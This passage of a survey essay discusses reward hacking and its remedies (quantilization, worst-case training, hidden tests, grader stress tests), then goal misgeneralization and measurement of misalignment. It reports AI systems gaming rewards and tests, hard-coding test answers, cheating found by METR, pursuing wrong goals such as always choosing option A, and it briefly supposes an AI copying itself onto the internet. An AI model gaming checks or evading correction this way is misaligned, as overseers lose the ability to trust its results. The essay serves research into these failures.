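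Early stopping ends training before the proxy diverges far from the goal. Gao and colleagues' curves suggest there is often a good place to stop, but the proxy reward is still rising there, so the developer needs an audit measure to find it. Choosing the version with the best audit result is a mild form of selection on the audit.

Quantilization, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, also limits the search, by picking at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of what a trusted starting model would write. If q is 10 percent, no answer can be more than ten times as likely as it was under the starting model, so the expected harm can be at most ten times what that model would cause, a limit that a divergence penalty doesn't give.

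In the earlier example with bluffs, picking at random from the top 16 percent of answers gave an average value of 1.17, whereas a long search for the highest score would almost always end with a bluff. But quantilization cannot make the system much better than the best tenth of what the starting model already does. A tenfold increase in the chance of a rare disaster may also be unacceptable.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

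A developer could also set the strictness of the penalty according to how much the proxy can be trusted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing it on r, the correlation between proxy and true reward under some reference behaviour. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of (L − 1)² over the reference behaviour, where L is how many times as often the trained system does something as the reference does.

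Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They measure gains from the reference behaviour in standard deviations and prove that

gain in true reward ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²),

where g is the gain in the proxy. The first term is the gain that the correlation leads one to expect, and the second is the most that an unlucky choice of true reward could take away. The proxy in the example with bluffs has a correlation of 0.76 with true value, which gives these figures:

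| Answers selected | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Score above 1 | −0.30 | 1.22 |
| Score above 2 | −1.97 | 1.10 |
| Score above 3 | −5.89 | −0.65 |

A developer relying on the guarantee would choose the mildest of these four options. That avoids the losses from very strict selection but gives up more than a third of the best gain in the table. The guarantee has to be this conservative because it covers every possible true reward with the same correlation, including ones much worse than the bluffs.

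Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management, a simple game about watering tomatoes, and language-model training. In the pandemic setting, for instance, the proxy left out political costs, which the true reward weighted as heavily as infections. The new method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and was competitive on the true reward. In the language-model setting, it also had a better worst case than a reward ensemble, which improved only a little on the reference behaviour.

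The comparison favours the new method because it is based on worst-case return, which the new method trains the system to raise. Some of the new method's advantage also came from estimating L more carefully, since the older method's worst case improved when Liu and colleagues gave it the same extra training for that estimate.

The method also requires a value for r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen value, the guarantee no longer holds.

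A correlation also gives no information about actions that the reference system never takes. In theory, these actions are unboundedly bad under the worst possible true reward, so the trained system should avoid them entirely. In practice, some systems took them, and the researchers excluded those runs from the worst-case figures and separately reported how often they occurred. A capable agent might find its most damaging exploits among these actions.

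### Changing and hidden tests

New questions stop pupils from memorising old answers, but teachers can still drill the kinds of question that usually appear. Texas changed its questions every year and still had this problem. AI benchmarks have it too, because a developer can train a model for a type of task without seeing the test.

*Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for NeurIPS 2026, analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If it publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing by improving on any others. If it instead draws one hidden task at random, the developer does best by improving on every task that might come up. This can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, as long as the developer believes the evaluator might know about them.

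A test with one task gives very noisy results, so evaluators need to use more, and each round then reveals more about what they test. Truong and colleagues prove that, for a developer who starts with the right idea of what matters, the loss to society is at most

4B × m / (m + N),

where m is the number of tasks revealed so far, N is the number that matter, and B is the largest possible difference between two models on one task. The loss cannot exceed B anyway, so the limit tells us nothing once m reaches a third of N. With 400 tasks and four revealed each week, that takes 34 weeks.

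A hidden test stays useful only if the evaluator keeps adding kinds of task it had missed, for example after users report failures. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks, based on a public benchmark, that drew on eight skills. The evaluator initially tested four of those skills. Without corrections, the loss grew throughout the 200 rounds. When the evaluator shifted 10 or 20 percent of its test towards the gaps each round, the loss rose at first and then fell.

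Replacing old questions with similar new ones would not have this effect. Truong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks publish all their tasks and seldom change them, which was the worst combination in the simulation. Adding tasks is slow, and HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. Keeping a test hidden also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether it is any good.

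Evaluators can test the grader as well as the model. *RubricRobustness* describes a tool that takes answers an AI grader has already scored and damages them by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. If the score hardly changes, the grader is not measuring quality well. These tests take little effort and can reveal an error that all the judges on a panel share. But they reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and a model may learn to exploit others during training. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests on answers from the trained model and after every repair to the grader.

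### Judgement in place of numbers

Campbell thought that numbers should build on ordinary judgement, not replace it. He wanted evaluators to systematically collect the opinions of a programme's staff, its clients and their families, and to include a proper history of the programme in their reports. If these accounts conflicted with the numbers, evaluators should treat the numbers as suspect until they understood why. He added that neither source was infallible.

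Judgement also needs something to compare with. Campbell criticised a plan for five anthropologists to spend five years studying a new programme in one city's schools. They arrived after the programme had started, had never studied another American school system, and would not study a similar city without the programme. He doubted that they could tell which of the things they saw the programme had caused.

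AI developers try to put judgement into writing, as general principles or as rubrics, which are lists of criteria that experts write and an AI grader checks. Unlike a comparison between two answers, a rubric can apply an absolute standard. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins with a superficial refusal and then provides malicious instructions. In a comparison, it might beat an answer that provides the instructions immediately, but a rubric can fail both answers because both are dangerous.

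However, a rubric produces a single number again once the grader adds up the criteria. If training rewards the total, the model may learn to meet the listed criteria and neglect whatever the experts left out. Anthropic found that advice based on its constitution improved behaviour well beyond the test cases, which suggests that written principles work better for teaching a model than for scoring it.

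Campbell had in mind something closer to what METR did when its staff inspected unusually high scores and found cheating. People can't read every answer in a training run, but they can read a sample and investigate when their impression conflicts with the score. This check becomes less reliable as models learn to write wrong answers that look right, so the readers also need tools for checking facts and running code.

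### Which remedies survive stronger optimization?

The penalty, early stopping and quantilization all limit how strongly the proxy is optimized, so they protect a developer only while the developer keeps that limit in place. The other remedies have to work however strongly training optimizes the proxy.

| Remedy | Does it survive stronger optimization? |
|---|---|
| Several reward models | Only against errors they do not share |
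| Audit measure | Yes, until developers train or select on it |
| Outside evaluators | Yes, if they have access and sound measures, and the model behaves the same when tested |
| Divergence penalty or early stopping | No, these only limit optimization |
| Quantilization | No, but it caps the increase in expected harm while the limit is in place |
| Training for the worst true reward | Yes, if r is not too high and the system avoids actions the reference never takes |
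| Hidden tests | Only if evaluators keep adding kinds of task they had missed |
| Stress tests of the grader | Only against faults that testers think of |
| Rubrics | Probably not, once training rewards the total |

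## What a perfect measure would leave unsolved

These remedies all either bring the score closer to the goal or limit the damage when the two differ. Even if the reward were right in every training case, the system could still learn to pursue a different goal, because more than one goal can fit the same rewards. People might also disagree about what the goal should have been.

### The coin at the end of the level

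Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a video game called CoinRun to demonstrate the first problem. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that earns points. The researchers trained an agent on many levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

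The reward was correct throughout, but during training "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same points, and the agent learned to go right. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its reward specified. It can do more harm than ordinary incompetence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a player that used the wrong order, the agent followed it and incurred repeated penalties, whereas moving at random would usually have scored about zero.

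The success rate alone can hide the problem, because an agent can run into many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. So two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

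Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But somebody has to think of the cases in which the two goals differ. In another test, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Because the target in training was always both yellow and a line, the agent could not have learned from the rewards whether colour or shape mattered.

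### Language models that answer A

Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained several models on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled.

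After the biased training, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 percent of the time, and its accuracy was 31 percent, compared with 82 percent without that training. These figures are consistent with the model correctly answering the quarter of questions where A is correct, plus the 6 percent where it chose something else. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut and kept their high accuracy.

Some models could still do the mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that one juice box cost two dollars more than another, which was option D, but then answered A. An AI judge found this kind of mismatch in 66 percent of the model's test answers, and a stricter check of the numbers found it in 19 percent.

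The habit also spread to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84 percent of 50 samples when that was option A, but never when it was option B, so the model had learned to favor option A rather than killing. Further training with shuffled answers reduced the figure only to 70 percent.

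Few real datasets contain such an obvious shortcut, but a subtler one may be common. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns to predict whether code is correct from labels that are always right. The agent might learn to report whether the code works or what the human engineer would say. These answers are the same as long as the engineer makes no mistakes, so we can't tell from the labels which one the agent has learned to report.

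### Does a trained system want reward?

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should not expect a trained system to aim mainly at reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that came before it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later find out what the button does, but nobody has rewarded it for pressing the button, so its training has given it no particular reason to. If the robot has come to care about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would change what it cares about.

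One objection is that training selects systems that get a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but most people care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have.

Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly without a model of the world, and says that starting from a language model might change the result. It probably does, because a language model has read about rewards and graders before this training starts, so training can strengthen reasoning about them. OpenAI has found such reasoning in its models. Hard-coding the answers to a test is weaker evidence of such reasoning, since a model that only tries to make tests pass would do it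 too.

Turner also advises people to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and to ask what training builds inside the system. This is useful advice, but the choice of reward still matters, because a reward for passing tests strengthens hard-coding whether or not the model cares about reward. Turner's argument is compatible with the reward hypothesis, since a reward can express a goal perfectly without giving the trained system that goal.

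The online essay *Reward Function Design* points out that an addictive drug would produce a strong reward in the brain, but many people judge taking it a bad plan and never try it. Some even take medicine that blocks the reward. This is sensible for the person, but a designer who relied on the reward to control behaviour would have lost that control. Further rewards can correct an AI system's judgement only after it has acted, which may be too late if it has copied itself onto the internet.

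According to the same essay, a drawback of early stopping is that the system's values depend more on what it happened to learn first.

### An old problem of generalization?

Theories of measurement have no close counterpart to goal misgeneralization. They deal with what a score shows about the thing measured, but a reward in training also shapes how the system it measures will behave later. Wedgwood's clay is a partial parallel, because a straight line and a curve could both fit the few degrees he had tested. But his mistake produced a wrong conversion table, not a system that pursued the wrong goal.

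Mishra and colleagues describe their result as a failure of construct validity because, after the biased training, their accuracy score no longer measured only mathematical ability. This explains how an evaluator could misread the score, but a theory of learning is needed to explain why the model preferred A.

Goal misgeneralization follows the logic of the old problem of induction. Any finite set of observations fits many rules, and the rules disagree about cases nobody has observed. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes that two neural networks can likewise do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both classify goal misgeneralization as a failure to generalize, but unlike most such failures, it results in a capable agent working towards the wrong end.

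*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) develops this reply into a method. Developers write many separate requirements instead of one overall reward. Each requirement has its own measure of loss, range of situations and highest acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to imitate human drivers on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in rare hazards. The system gets no extra credit for exceeding a requirement, so smooth driving on easy roads cannot make up for collisions. Developers train the system on some requirements and test it on others it has not seen.

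They prove how large such a test must be. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and a violation counts as serious if the loss exceeds its limit by more than γ. Developers draw n new requirements at random, try k examples of each, and accept the system only if its average loss is within the limit on every one. If

n ≥ 2 log(1/δ) / ε and k ≥ log 2 / (2γ²),

then a system that seriously violates more than a share ε of all the requirements has at most a probability δ of passing. With ε and δ at 5 percent and γ at 0.1, this takes 120 requirements and 35 examples of each, or 4,200 examples.

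The guarantee covers only the collection of requirements that the developers draw from. If none of them moved the coin, the CoinRun agent would pass. If one in 50 did, a test of 120 requirements would include none of these about 9 percent of the time, and the guarantee would allow this because 2 percent is below the 5 percent limit. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture people's intentions is still an open problem. They also have no general theorem about when success in training extends to unseen requirements.

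Formal proofs are a rare exception, because a sound checker can examine every proof the system produces, both during training and afterward. People can reject any proof that fails the check before relying on it, whatever goal the system has learned.

### When people want different things

Even with a correct measure, someone must decide what to measure. Alexandrova, one of the two philosophers who criticised questionnaires on well-being, calls many findings about well-being "mixed claims" because they are empirical but use a term that nobody can define without a value judgement. For example, whether having children raises well-being may depend on which account of well-being a researcher adopts. Alexandrova wants researchers to state their value judgements openly and consult the people their research affects, rather than give up on such research.

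"Helpful" has the same difficulty, since raters want different things from an answer. More careful measurement can reduce errors from inattention, but it cannot make raters want the same thing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses a distinction by Hanna Wallach and colleagues between a background concept, which people understand differently, and a systematised concept, the definition a test adopts. Researchers can validate the test against its definition, but they still need a reason for choosing that definition. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined 94 alignment papers and argues that the field has paid too little attention to what human values are and whose values AI should follow.

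LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes this question central. He borrows the economic model of a principal who delegates work to an agent, and locates misalignment along three axes:

- Objectives: the system's formal objective may be a poor proxy for the true one.
- Information: people may be unable to observe, predict or verify what the system does.
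- Principals: the people with a stake in the system may want different things.

Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on the others. A system can have a good proxy and be easy to inspect, yet serve its developers at the expense of the people it affects. LaCroix therefore holds that a system is aligned only relative to particular principals and only to some degree. He is less convincing when he says that a proxy is the objective from the system's point of view, because the CoinRun agent was rewarded for collecting coins but pursued the end of the level.

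LaCroix also objects that training on human feedback usually aims at average preferences. Suppose 60 percent of users rate answer A at 9 and the other 40 percent rate it at 1, while the same groups rate answer B at 6 and 5. Answer A has the higher average, 5.8 against 5.6, but a developer who wanted to avoid serving any group badly would choose B. Even with perfectly accurate ratings, developers would still have to decide whether to maximize the average or protect the worst-served group.

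People who disagree about values might agree on a fair procedure for choosing, such as a vote. LaCroix accepts that this can reduce conflict, but points out that the chosen goal would still need a proxy and that somebody would still have to check the system. He also doubts that real procedures can be completely fair, because some people have more power and expertise than others. He therefore regards alignment as a continuing task for institutions.

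### Can anyone measure misalignment?

LaCroix then makes a stronger claim, that degrees of misalignment cannot be measured, even in principle, for sufficiently complex goals. He argues that measuring the gap between a proxy and the true objective would require formalising the true objective. A reliable measure of the gap would let us design a better proxy, which he thinks we cannot do.

This does not follow, because people can often recognise failures without a formula for success. Suppose experts spend a day on each of 400 answers and find that 80 failed the people who asked for them. The failure rate is about 20 percent, give or take four points. This check is too slow to score millions of training answers, but it is still a measurement. Developers can also use the results to improve the proxy, although they will then need a fresh check. LaCroix could reply that the experts' judgement is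 itself a proxy. That adds a source of error to the estimate, but every instrument has some error, and this does not make measurement impossible.

Thermometry also began without a true standard, and physicists had to improve their instruments by the kind of bootstrapping that Cronbach and Meehl admired. In the 1840s, as Chang recounts, the French physicist Victor Regnault used a test that needed no standard, comparing thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. Regnault preferred air thermometers because they agreed much better, even when he filled them with air of different densities.

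Regnault's reasoning assumes that a body has only one temperature at a time. But two people who disagree about an answer may both be right about what they want, so their disagreement does not show that either judgement is faulty. Reasoning like his therefore helps only after somebody has decided whose goal to measure and how to understand it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly holds that people can in principle test alignment against a specified target, but denies that human values supply a single, fixed one.

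The target would also have to remain stable for long enough. Silver's melting point does not depend on what thermometer makers do, but *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) warns that contact with AI systems may cause people to drift away from their ideals. A rising satisfaction score could then mean either that the system had improved or that its users had come to want what it offers.

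Developers would need fixed points too, like the freezing and boiling of water. Cases that nearly everyone judges alike could serve, such as an agent that prevents power cuts by loosening a grid's safety limits. For the cases in between, developers would need several methods with unrelated errors. Physicists also gained a theory of heat that explained why their thermometers worked, but there is no comparable theory of helpfulness. Without one, developers may be able to show that one version of a system serves a group better than another, but not how far either is from ideal. LaCroix himself needs at least these comparisons, because he wants institutions to ask whether a system is "aligned enough", for whom and with what downsides.

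### Is alignment only a measurement problem?

The opposite view is that alignment is wholly a problem of measurement. In one version, everything people pursue is a stand-in for how their experience feels, on a scale from suffering to well-being. If that feeling is a physical quantity, like temperature, developers can build better instruments instead of trying to write down human values. This is attractive because a live measurement of people's experience would respond to situations nobody had foreseen, while a reward model has to extrapolate from old choices.

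Nobody has shown that well-being is a quantity that instruments could measure. Many people also want things besides good feelings, such as honest friends. Even a perfect meter would not settle how to weigh one person's well-being against another's. If one policy raises ten people's well-being by 3 points each and another raises one person's by 40, the second produces the larger total gain, 40 points against 30, but the meter does not show that the total is what matters.

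Goal misgeneralization would remain as well. A system rewarded according to the meter might learn to produce whatever accompanied good feelings in training, such as smiles or praise. The meter would show the error only after the system had acted, because it can measure how people feel now but not how they would feel if a plan were carried out.
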